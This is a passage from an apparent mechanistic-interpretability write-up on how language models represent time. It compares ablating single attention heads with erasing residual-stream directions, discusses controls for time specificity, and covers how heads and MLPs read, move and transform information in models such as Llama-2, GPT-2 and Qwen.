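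Removing one attention head may have little effect even when erasing the direction it writes to has a large one, because the residual stream is the sum of many components' outputs. Suppose ten heads each add 0.1 to the value along the direction for a year. Removing one head leaves 0.9, and the model's answer may not change. Erasing the direction removes all ten contributions. The time-reinstatement head is unusual because removing a single direction from its output damages performance.

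This may help to explain the modest effect of the temporal heads in Llama-2. When Park and colleagues removed them, wrong answers about South Korea's president became especially likely around 2002–2003 and 2007–2008, when the office was about to change hands. Errors should occur there if removing the heads only makes the model less precise about the year, since mistaking 2005 for 2006 doesn't change the answer when the same person was president in both years. The model may also be less certain around a change of president to begin with, so that any damage shows up there first.

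Researchers need different controls to show that a head or a direction is specific to time. They should check whether removing a head also harms tasks unrelated to time, as Park and colleagues did with trivia questions and facts that don't change over time. A direction should still work when time varies but its usual correlates do not. The prompts about troubleshooting and culture don't isolate time in this way, because their long-term options also sound more strategic. The random nouns come closer, since they have no topic or plot that could develop over the text.

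A study can also identify only the direction or only the heads. For the choice between "was" and "will", researchers found a direction in the activations at the year that controls the tense, but not the heads that carry its effect to the verb. For temporal heads, researchers found the heads that attend to the year but did not identify a direction in their output that distinguishes 2004 from 2009.

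### Do directions hold content and heads move it?

A direction in the activations holds a passage's position in the text, and the time-reinstatement head copies that position from the passage's first appearance to its quotation. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 begins similarly, with heads that copy a war's start year to the token where the model predicts the end year.

The mathematics of attention supports a version of this division. A head's attention weights determine which token positions it takes information from, while its value and output matrices determine which directions it reads from and writes to. A complete description of how a head moves information therefore has to include these directions.

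These matrices can change the content as well as copy it, as when successor heads turn Monday into Tuesday. Conversely, some directions help determine where information comes from. One such direction makes Qwen2.5-7B retrieve the second fact in a list instead of the first.

An MLP reads information along some directions and writes a result along others, at the same token. It can't move information between tokens, but it does more than hold content, so it fits neither half of the description. In the greater-than circuit, MLPs turn the copied start year into a preference for later years. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer 18 MLP combines a month and an interval into a sum. The time neurons in Llama-2 are a smaller example, because each is part of an MLP and writes along its own direction.

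Directions specify what both heads and MLPs read and write. For the choices in Qwen3-4B, attention in layers 21 and 24 might itself turn a deadline into a preference, or it might deliver information that MLPs convert beforehand or afterward. Patching whole layers at every token at once can't distinguish these explanations. One would have to patch individual heads and MLPs at particular tokens and check where a direction for the choice first replaces a direction for the deadline.
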